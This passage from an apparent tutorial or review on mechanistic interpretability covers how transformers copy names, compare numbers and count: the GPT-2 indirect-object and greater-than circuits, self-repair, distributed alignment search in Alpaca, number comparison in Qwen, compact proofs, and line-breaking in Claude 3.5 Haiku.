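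However, in-context learning doesn't require induction heads. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. When training included many different chains, an induction circuit formed abruptly. It averaged over earlier matches, so if A had been followed by B twice and by C once, it favoured B over C by two to one. When there were few chains, the model instead learned to identify which chain had produced the sequence and recalled that chain's probabilities from its weights. For intermediate numbers of chains, the induction circuit formed first and the memorising one later replaced it.

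### Choosing between two names

Induction copies whatever followed the last match. The Mary-and-John task instead requires copying the name that has occurred only once. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fall into seven groups, which the table lists in roughly the order they act on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Layers | Where they act | What they do |
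|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 1, 4 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Previous token | 2 | 3, 5 | "went" | Record that "John" came before |
| Induction | 4 | 6, 7 | Second "John" | Match that record and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 8, 9 | Final "to" | Fetch the signal from the second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | 10, 11 | Final "to" | Avoid "John" and copy "Mary" |
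| Negative name mover | 2 | 11, 12 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 10–12 | Final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Normally, an induction head at the second "John" would attend to "went" and predict it as the next word. In this circuit, the induction heads do attend to "went", but the S-inhibition heads use their output as a signal of where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the model gets this position signal from attention to "went". Only two of the four induction heads behaved clearly as such on repeated random tokens, and the other two had more diffuse attention patterns.

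The repeated name reaches the S-inhibition heads by two routes, one through the duplicate-token heads and one through the previous-token and induction heads. The circuit relies on both routes. Removing the duplicate-token heads reduced the average lead of "Mary" over "John" to 0.60, and removing the induction heads reduced it to 0.97.

The S-inhibition heads then tell the name movers what to avoid in two ways, by identifying the repeated name and by indicating where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. With both signals intact, the lead was 3.55. Reversing the name signal alone reduced it to 1.77, while reversing the position signal alone took it to −0.99, so that the model preferred the wrong name. They found that a simple sum approximates all the combinations they tried:

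$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the original lead. The position signal seems to be relative, because the lead hardly changed when the replacement outputs came from sentences with a longer beginning but the same distance between the two Johns.

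This account describes in detail how the heads communicate, but it doesn't explain why the circuit failed the hardest completeness test despite keeping 87% of the model's lead. One of the sets of heads that exposed the failure contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because that set spans three groups, it gives little indication of what function the circuit is missing.

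Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The role of the MLPs is unexplained too. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer changed the lead to −1.1, so the model ranked the wrong name higher.

### When other heads take over

The eight backup heads help keep the lead almost intact when the name movers are gone, but they do not all behave alike. Before Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, four of the backups already resembled weak name movers, two copied both names equally, and two attended mainly to "John". The count of eight is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on a cut-off for how large an effect a head must have.

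Part of this apparent self-repair came from the negative name movers, which lowered the lead less after the removal, and one of them even began to raise it. Later work offers an explanation called copy suppression, in which a head attends to an earlier word that the model already predicts and lowers that word's probability. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", such a head has less to suppress.

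McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. This means the compensation can't be due only to dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as a cause. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer while the model recalled a fact, one later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. Late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less.

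In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after they removed a helpful head.

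Some of the repair requires no backup mechanism. Before the final logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, an operation called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and $d$ is the head's direct contribution, a head in the last layer with nothing else downstream changes the logit by about

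$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\, d$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, $d$ is 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by about 2%. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured.

Layers can also counteract each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream, and the size of the correction depends on what that layer wrote. Ablating the earlier layer would then also remove some of the correction, so the effect would look smaller than the layer's own contribution. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the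 backup heads in the name circuit, but it complicates ablation in many newer models. A small effect from removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, we would learn little about the rest of the model from 26 heads used for one kind of sentence. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether tasks share components in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model. They first found a similar name circuit there, then traced the circuit for a task in which a prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the pencil's colour.

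Of the 32 heads that appear in either circuit, 25 appear in both. In both circuits, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy an answer. The circuits differ in the step between these. In the name task, S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from a name. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the question to the end of the prompt and steer the movers towards a colour. When Merullo and colleagues prevented the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours.

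Without intervention, GPT-2 medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 81.5%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. Forcing a negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours as well raised accuracy to 93.7%. These results show that the connection between the S-inhibition and mover heads works on a task with very different wording. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong.

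However, Merullo and colleagues point out that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a span of years with a later year shares essentially no heads or behaviours with its name circuit. Copying parts recur in tasks that involve choosing something from the text, but not in all tasks.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name circuit through training using saved snapshots of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The general method stayed similar across model sizes and during training, though individual heads gained and lost roles and larger models used more components. In GPT-2 small, the copy suppression heads lower the score of the right name, but in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the wrong one, which helps with the task. Chen and colleagues, using their method of tracing credit without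 interventions, found signs of the same duplicate detection in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The method of solving the task therefore seems to carry over between models better than a list of the heads involved does.

### The number of dependent steps

An induction circuit takes two dependent steps. One head records each token's predecessor, and a later head matches the record and copies what followed. The longest traced chain in the name circuit has four:

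1. A previous-token head records "John" at "went".
2. An induction head at the second "John" finds the record.
3. An S-inhibition head carries the resulting signal to the final "to".
4. A name mover uses the signal to avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

The route through the duplicate-token heads takes three steps because it needs no record of the previous token. The colour circuit also takes three steps, or four when it detects the repeated object by induction. These counts include only attention heads, and the unexplained MLPs may add steps between them. Even without them, the four-step chain runs from the third to the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Induction over several hops, where each match starts from the result of the previous one, needs an even longer chain.

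## How does a transformer compare numbers?

A copying head can only supply a token already in the prompt, but comparing numbers may require one that isn't. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any number from 33 to 99 is a sensible continuation, and none appears in the sentence. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how GPT-2 small produces such a number. Most of the computation happens in the MLPs, which the work on the name circuit left unexplained.

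### Later years in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of this form, with 120 nouns such as "war", "siege" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, here "17" and "32", so when a prompt stops after "17", the model has to predict the last two digits. The researchers left out years that GPT-2 treats as a single token, such as 1700, because the token "17" is never followed by "00" in ordinary text.

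Many answers are correct, so a difference between two logits would not do as a metric. If $s$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit year $y$, the metric is

$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

The probability difference, which is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small averages 0.817, and its most likely continuation was a valid year every time. A model that always answered "99" would score perfectly without comparing any numbers, so Hanna and colleagues also measured the sharpness of the cutoff, $p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$, where $s$ is the last two digits of the start year. This averages 0.06.

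The contrast prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. If a component matters, patching it with "1701" in place of "1732" should make all the years after 01 more likely, including the wrong ones up to 32, and so lower the metric. Path patching backwards from the logits identified seven attention heads, in layers 6 to 10, and the MLPs of the last four layers.

1. At the final "17", the heads attend to "32" and copy it. Multiplying their output by the unembedding matrix (a technique called the logit lens) shows that the token they raise most is "32" itself, which would be a wrong answer.
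2. The MLP in layer 9 works mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct route to the logits lowers performance by 14%, while patching its route through the other MLPs lowers it by 39%.
3. The MLPs in layers 10 and 11 raise the years above 32.
4. The MLP in layer 12 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which fits the fact that few wars last longer.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the real prompts and gave the rest of the model the 01 prompts. The metric came to 0.727, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's performance. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −0.366, so GPT-2 put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. They also traced the year's representation back to the embeddings, through the first four MLPs and three heads in the first layer, with almost no further loss in performance.

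The next question is how an MLP turns "32" into higher logits for 33 to 99. Each neuron has a fixed profile $w_n(y)$, which says how much it raises or lowers each output year, and the start year only determines how strongly the neuron fires, $a_n(s)$. The MLP's direct effect on the logit of year $y$ is then approximately

$$\sum_n a_n(s)\, w_n(y)$$

Computing greater-than takes several neurons, because each neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of scores across the end years, and the correct pattern changes with the start year. Suppose one neuron fires for start years from 30 on and lowers the scores of end years up to 30, while another fires for start years from 60 on and lowers the scores of end years from 31 to 60. For a start year of 45, only the first neuron fires. For 75, both fire and lower the scores of all end years up to 60. More neurons of this kind make the cutoff more precise.

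GPT-2's neurons have less tidy profiles, but they combine in the same way. Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 11 hardly affect the model's output on the task. The ten most important ones add up to a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

Hanna and colleagues could not establish what makes the neurons fire at the right strengths. The heads' outputs are arranged in order of the start year, which a comparison could use, but removing the dimensions that showed this order changed performance little. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could read from the outputs reduced the metric only to 0.647. *Beyond Components* (2025), a later analysis of the heads' weights, found that one of the seven heads locates the year through several independent directions, so removing a few may leave others that do the same job.

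### Prompts that trigger the circuit

If the circuit compares numbers in general, it should work on other sentences. Hanna and colleagues tested it on several, shown here with 32 as the number to exceed.

| Prompt | GPT-2's continuation | Part played by the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Larger, correct | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
| A price range for a luxury item, from 1732 dollars to 17… | Larger, correct | Recovers 88.9% |
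| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Larger, correct | Recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Repeats 32, wrong | GPT-2 uses other components |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Larger, wrong | Same circuit |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Larger, wrong | Same circuit |

The two wrong answers at the bottom are good evidence about the mechanism. GPT-2 has no matching circuit for "less than", so a sentence that resembles the usual template activates the greater-than circuit even when the answer should be smaller. The circuit is also active on random sequences of four-digit numbers, where any next number would be valid. When these sequences are short, GPT-2 mostly predicts a number larger than the last one.

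Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. The patching results are consistent with the MLPs storing a lookup table of the years that come after each start year. Even with such a table, GPT-2 would have to recognise when to use it and find the right entry, which is more than recalling a sentence from training.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports the same behaviour in three models newer than GPT-2, all in the 1-billion-parameter class, which rank a valid year first 99.6% of the time. The heads that attend most selectively to the start year are at different depths in each model, but attention patterns alone can't show whether those heads have the same function as GPT-2's.

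### Two bounds in Alpaca 7B

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, compares a number with two thresholds. The prompt sets a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and asks whether a given amount falls inside it. Alpaca gets 85% of such questions right.

Instead of looking for important components and then asking what they compute, Wu and colleagues began with candidate algorithms and searched the model for their intermediate results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". The four candidates differ in the result they expect to find inside the model:

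- whether the amount is above the lower bound
- whether it is above the lower bound and, separately, whether it is below the upper bound
- the midpoint between the bounds, from which the model would measure the amount's distance
- the pair of bounds, stored as one unit

All four algorithms always give the correct answer, so we can't distinguish them by Alpaca's answers alone, but we can with interchange interventions. Suppose the amount in the first run is 9.50, which is above the lower bound but not below the upper one, and the amount in the second run is 3.50, which passes both checks. If Alpaca stores the two checks separately, copying the upper-bound result from the second run into the first should change the answer from "No" to "Yes", while copying the lower-bound result should change nothing.

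The difficulty is finding where in the residual stream such a result lies, since it may be spread over many of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Distributed alignment search, the method that Mueller and colleagues used to look for a carry in addition, learns the directions from examples. It works on one layer and token position at a time:

1. Multiply the residual stream from both runs by a rotation matrix $R$, so that each new coordinate can be a mixture of all the old ones.
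2. Replace some of the first run's new coordinates with those of the second run.
3. Rotate back and let the rest of the model run.
4. Compare the output with the answer the algorithm predicts, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer. Alpaca's own weights stay fixed.

In the original method, the researcher has to decide how many coordinates to replace, and trying every number up to 4,096 would take too long. Wu and colleagues' version, boundless distributed alignment search, learns this number too. For one variable, the new residual stream is

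$$x' = R^{-1}\left[(1-m)\odot R\,x_{\text{first}} + m\odot R\,x_{\text{second}}\right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The mask $m$ has values between 0 and 1, and learnable boundaries determine which coordinates it selects. At first the boundaries are soft, so a coordinate can be a blend of both runs. They sharpen during training until each coordinate comes entirely from one run or the other. In successful searches, a variable ended up with 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates.

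As in the addition test, the score is the share of successful swaps. It was 0.90 for the lower-bound check alone and 0.86 for the two separate checks. The midpoint scored 0.70 and the pair of bounds 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the others. Since Alpaca answers only 85% of ordinary questions correctly, the first two scores are about as high as one could expect. The single check probably scores higher than the two checks because aligning two variables at once is harder.

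A rotation matrix with 16.8 million adjustable numbers might create a pattern instead of finding one. To check, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a model of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The search scored up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always guessing the most common answer, but its score fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In Alpaca, directions learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 when tested with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The two-check directions still scored 0.83 when the researchers added irrelevant text, or when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no.

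This is strong evidence that Alpaca represents the results of the two checks. The results are clearest at layer 10 of 32, a token or two after the amount, and later reappear at the final token. But the search doesn't show how the model computes them, because it doesn't identify the heads that bring the amount and the bounds together or the neurons that compare them. Wu and colleagues also note that even a perfect score would not rule out other correct descriptions, and that they could only test algorithms they had thought of.

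### From two numbers to one answer

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces this missing part for a simpler comparison in another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt gives one worked example, then a sentence to complete, such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Qwen answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

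1. At each number, the residual stream holds the number's size along a single direction. The model's full representation of numbers is curved, but exchanging only this direction at the first number changed the answer as predicted 94% of the time. A language model that compares line length with line width does use the curve, as work on counting shows.
2. About halfway through the model's 28 layers, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The copy arrives along a direction $v_1$ that is almost perpendicular to the second number's direction $v_2$. The stream now contains $v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ increase with the numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each pair of numbers is therefore a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger.
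3. In the same layer's MLP, six important neurons each respond to part of this plane. Some compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others mark which range the numbers fall in.
4. Six neurons in the next layer's MLP combine these partial results into a comparison that works over the whole range. They write the outcome along one direction.

Qwen represents the result of a comparison as the position of the larger number rather than its value. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a run on the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), Qwen answered 3, the first number in its own prompt. The twelve neurons are among almost 38,000 in the two MLPs. Holding them at their old values greatly weakened the effect of changing a point on the plane.

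Probing results from other models also suggest that transformers represent the outcome of a comparison separately from the sizes of the two numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), estimates of each number's size, read from the activations, were useless for telling which number was larger when the two differed by less than about 15%. A classifier trained to read the outcome directly from the activations was right more than 95% of the time in the higher layers, though it also did worse on close pairs.

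Given three numbers, Qwen computes at the second and third numbers, in the same layers, whether each is the largest so far. The second comparison doesn't seem to depend on the result of the first. A later head combines the two results at the end of the prompt. Hindupur and colleagues haven't worked out how that head selects the right position, and their swaps shifted the logits but seldom changed the answer in a usable way.

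The study used distributed alignment search to find several of the directions, so some of that method's risks remain. In one attempt with 16 training examples, the learned direction worked on all of them but on 69% of new ones. The study then used 128 examples and relied on the heads and neurons as additional evidence. It claims only that the mechanism is sufficient to change the answer, since Qwen may also reach the answer in other ways.

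### Proofs about the largest number

The scores for GPT-2, Alpaca and Qwen are averages over samples of prompts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead sought to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

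The answer is already in the input, so the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last. For 12, 40, 38 and 7, the head puts about 92% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 38. The softmax compares all the numbers at once, without a chain of pairwise comparisons.

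A proof consists of a general argument that holds for any weights and a calculation on the weights of the particular model. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. Shorter proofs use facts about the mechanism to avoid checking every case.

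| How the proof works | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but bound each component separately | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also reduce the attention scores to a single "size" direction, with a cheap bound on the error | 31.6% | 2 million |

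The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the model answers correctly whichever single wrong number fills the remaining places, it also answers correctly when a mixture of those numbers fills them, so the proof only needs to check sequences made of the largest number, the last number and one other. When a check fails, the proof counts every sequence that depends on it as an error, although the model may get many of them right, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

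The third proof uses the fact that attention rises with a number's size, whatever the last number is. Instead of checking every number far enough below the maximum, it assumes the worst one in that group. The fourth row shows how much such worst-case assumptions can weaken the guarantee. Suppose one component contributes 5 and another −5 for one input, and the signs are reversed for another input. The sum is always 0, but taking the worst value of each component separately gives −10. Moving the shared part from one component to the other before looking for the worst case avoids this, and it raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

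The last row saves almost no operations overall, because the calculation still has to multiply out the matrices that determine what the head copies. Gross and colleagues could see that the head copies, but not how its weights do so with only 32 dimensions for 64 numbers, so they could not shorten that part of the proof.

The other obstacle was the way small errors combine. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Its strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table with that direction leaves only a small error. Replacing each of the four matrices with its own strongest direction should make the proof shorter still, but it introduces four errors, and the proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The bound on the total error was then orders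 of magnitude above the true error, too loose for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

For example, if 100 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, they usually add up to about 1, but the worst case is 10. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the errors largely cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists, which would be a greater problem in models with more layers.

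The method also works on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the second type of proof guaranteed accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, respectively, in under two minutes. Running the model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. But these longer inputs need only one attention step, so they don't test whether the proofs can cover a longer chain of dependent steps.

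### Three meanings of "explained"

For GPT-2, an explanation is a list of parts with tested roles. Hanna and colleagues can use it to say which parts produce a wrong answer to "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", but the 89.5% is an average and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular sentence. For Alpaca, which is about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small, an explanation is a pair of intermediate results. Wu and colleagues can predict the effect of changing either one without knowing which parts of the model produced it. For the largest-of-four models, a good explanation allows a short proof with a high guarantee. The guarantee covers every input, but it doesn't identify all the inputs the model gets wrong.

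*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations obtained by other methods. The proof's guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy, and the proof's length measures the explanation's simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some support for this approach. Among certain proofs of the same type, the guarantee was higher for models that fit the explanation better because their attention scores came closer to a single direction. But across all their proofs, using more of the explanation gave lower guarantees, because each simplification left out something the model does.

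Later proofs cover somewhat richer models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal account of how an MLP carries out its part of modular (clock-face) addition, which earlier work had left unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies models that combine elements of mathematical groups, and for a substantial fraction of them it proves accuracy guarantees close to the true accuracy. Both studies use small networks trained on one task. A comparable proof for the greater-than circuit would have to bound the worst effect that everything outside the circuit could have, through four MLPs and the normalisation between layers.

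## How does a transformer count?

The prompt usually doesn't state the count, so the model has to compute it from items that may be spread over many tokens. Only attention heads gather information from several positions, and they do so by taking a weighted average. A circuit that closes brackets in Python code shows how a model can use an average as a count, and when this goes wrong.

### Closing a nested list

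Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each part has few connections to trace. In one of their tasks, the model has to end a list. A flat list that begins "[1, 2" needs one closing bracket, while a nested list that begins "[[1, 2" needs two. The model does this in three steps:

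1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three entries of the residual stream. A head in the third layer adds these entries into a single value, which acts as a detector for open brackets.
2. The same head attends almost equally to every token so far, so it writes the average of the detector over the whole context. The size of this average represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in the fifth layer uses the average as its query. An attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for the head's attention, absorbs nearly all of it when the average is small. When the average is large enough, the tokens win and the head raises the logit of the double bracket.

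The softmax in the third step turns a graded quantity into a yes-or-no decision. Gao and colleagues draw a simplified circuit with seven nodes and four connections. Heads in the fourth layer repeat the averaging and amplify the result, so they removed these heads and scaled up the first average to compensate. They also left out a final MLP in the same way. Replacing the repeated average with a multiple of the first raised the model's loss by 0.0007, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004, so the two averages are probably close to redundant.

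Averaging should lead to two kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the model writes a double bracket when the average exceeds 0.15.

| Context | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Single, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Double, correct |
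| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Single, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched open brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Double, wrong |

In the third row, the list is still nested, but thirty more tokens have lowered the average. Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full, unpruned model. It failed to write the double bracket on long nested lists, and these failures correlated with the size of the average. A comment containing unmatched open brackets made it close a flat list with a double bracket.

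Dense models of similar capability (ordinary models, without the restriction on weights) also failed on long nested lists, so they may also rely on an average. But Gao and colleagues did not trace the circuit in those models, and the same error could have a different cause there.

### What exact counting requires

The dilution comes from the softmax, which makes a head's attention shares add up to 1. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) illustrates the problem with the sequences 10 and 1100. Half the digits in each are ones. Attention without any information about position or order produces the same average for both, because that average depends on the proportion of ones and not on how many there are.

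A model can recover the number if it has something fixed to compare with. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer models to report, for each token in a sequence, how often that token occurs. For A, B, D, D, B, B the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Some of the models also received a marker at the start of every sequence. If a head gives equal attention to the marker and to each of $c$ matching tokens, and none to the others, the marker's share is

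$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

The marker's share of the attention is one half when the token occurs once and one quarter when it occurs three times, regardless of the sequence's length. The MLP then has to read only one quantity. One trained model with two MLP neurons reached 99.9% accuracy by reading the marker's share, although its single head, unlike the one in this example, attended less to matching tokens than to others.

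Behrens and colleagues call this relation-based counting, because it works by comparing tokens with each other. Softmax models without the marker had to use a different method, inventory-based counting, in which the MLP has a neuron for each type of token and extracts the relevant type's share from the average. This share determines the count because every sequence had ten tokens. With 32 types of token, these models reached near-perfect accuracy only when the residual stream had more than 32 dimensions and the MLP had more than 32 neurons.

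*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses how these requirements grow. Let $d$ be the width of the residual stream, $m$ the number of token types and $n$ the length of the sequence. When $d \ge m$, each type can have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and one head and one MLP can count occurrences of any token exactly. When $d < m$, the directions overlap, as features do in superposition, and the interference accumulates over the sequence. Once $m$ is at least $2d$, this method's error on some inputs grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$.

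A head can avoid the overlap by attending only to copies of the token it is counting. Each of $c$ copies then receives $1/c$ of the attention, and the MLP has to convert this share back into $c$. The conversion gets harder as $c$ grows because the shares for neighboring counts get closer together. The shares for 1 and 2 copies are 1 and 0.5, but those for 50 and 51 copies differ by only 0.0004. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to $n$ for this to work.

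Finding how often the most frequent token occurs is harder still. In a one-layer model, the product of width, number of heads and bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of $m$ and $n$. This is because the model must handle sequences in which neither half repeats a token. The highest count is then 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't, so the heads must pass on enough information about the first half to check every token in the second. The bound does not apply to deeper models, where every position can store part of the information.

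Yehudai and colleagues also trained small models with widths of 16, 32 and 64. As the vocabulary grew, the models' error rose until they did no better than always guessing the average count. Wider models, and models with more layers and heads, reached that point at larger vocabularies. The paper describes a sharp threshold at $d = m$, but accuracy declined fairly gradually in these experiments. Models trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones.

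Large language models have far more token types than dimensions, so they are on the difficult side of this threshold. But many counting tasks do not require a model to distinguish every token type. A model needs only one detector to count brackets, and only the length of each token to count characters.

### Where to break a line

Plain text often has a maximum line width, and a model continuing such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, does this. They rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude predicted the line breaks well at every width.

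Suppose a model is writing text with a limit of 50 characters per line, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The line is 42 characters long, which leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. The model has to infer the limit from earlier lines, and its input is only a list of tokens, which doesn't include any of these lengths.

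**Counting the characters.** The embeddings already contain the approximate length of each token. Heads in the first layer add these lengths up, using the last line break as a fixed reference, much as the small models used the start marker. Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified head that gives every token since the line break the same share $\alpha$ and leaves the rest of its attention on the line break, which contributes nothing. If token $j$ has $\ell_j$ characters, the head writes

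$$\alpha \sum_j \ell_j$$

Because $\alpha$ stays the same as the line grows, the result is proportional to the total length. The head's attention is used up after $1/\alpha$ tokens, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ it can count at most 20 tokens.

Claude's heads count more roughly, and different heads cover different parts of the line. One head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends only to the line break, it outputs an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. Once it has stopped attending to the line break entirely, it outputs about 40, roughly the length of eight tokens, and adjusts this down for short tokens and up for long ones. Other heads make this switch at different points in the line. Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in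 the first two layers account for 97%.

**Finding the space left.** Tokens that contain a line break carry a similar count of the preceding line's length. Later in the model, "boundary heads" compare this length with the character count of the current line. Their query and key matrices align each character count with a line width slightly larger than itself, so a head attends to the last line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives about the same output for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so Claude uses several, each most sensitive at a different distance from the limit. Their summed outputs distinguish all the distances that matter.

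**Comparing the space left with the next word.** Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary therefore separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't, like the straight line that separates pairs of numbers in Qwen. Gurnee and colleagues computed this boundary from averages and tested it on individual positions in text. It scored a random position before a line break above a random other position 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Claude's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

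### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve on which each count has a position, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The researchers also found ten features that describe the same representation. Each feature responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Usually two or three features are active at once, and their relative strengths show where on the curve the count lies.

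The simplest alternative would be a single direction, along which the vector gets longer as the count rises, but this would be a poor format for the boundary heads. Although a probe (a simple model trained to read a quantity from the activations) can predict the count along one direction, accounting for 98.5% of its variation, an attention score multiplies a query by a key. If the query were the count and the key the width, a count of 50 with a width of 150 would score 7,500, and a count of 45 with a width of 50 would score 2,250, even though only the second line is nearly full.

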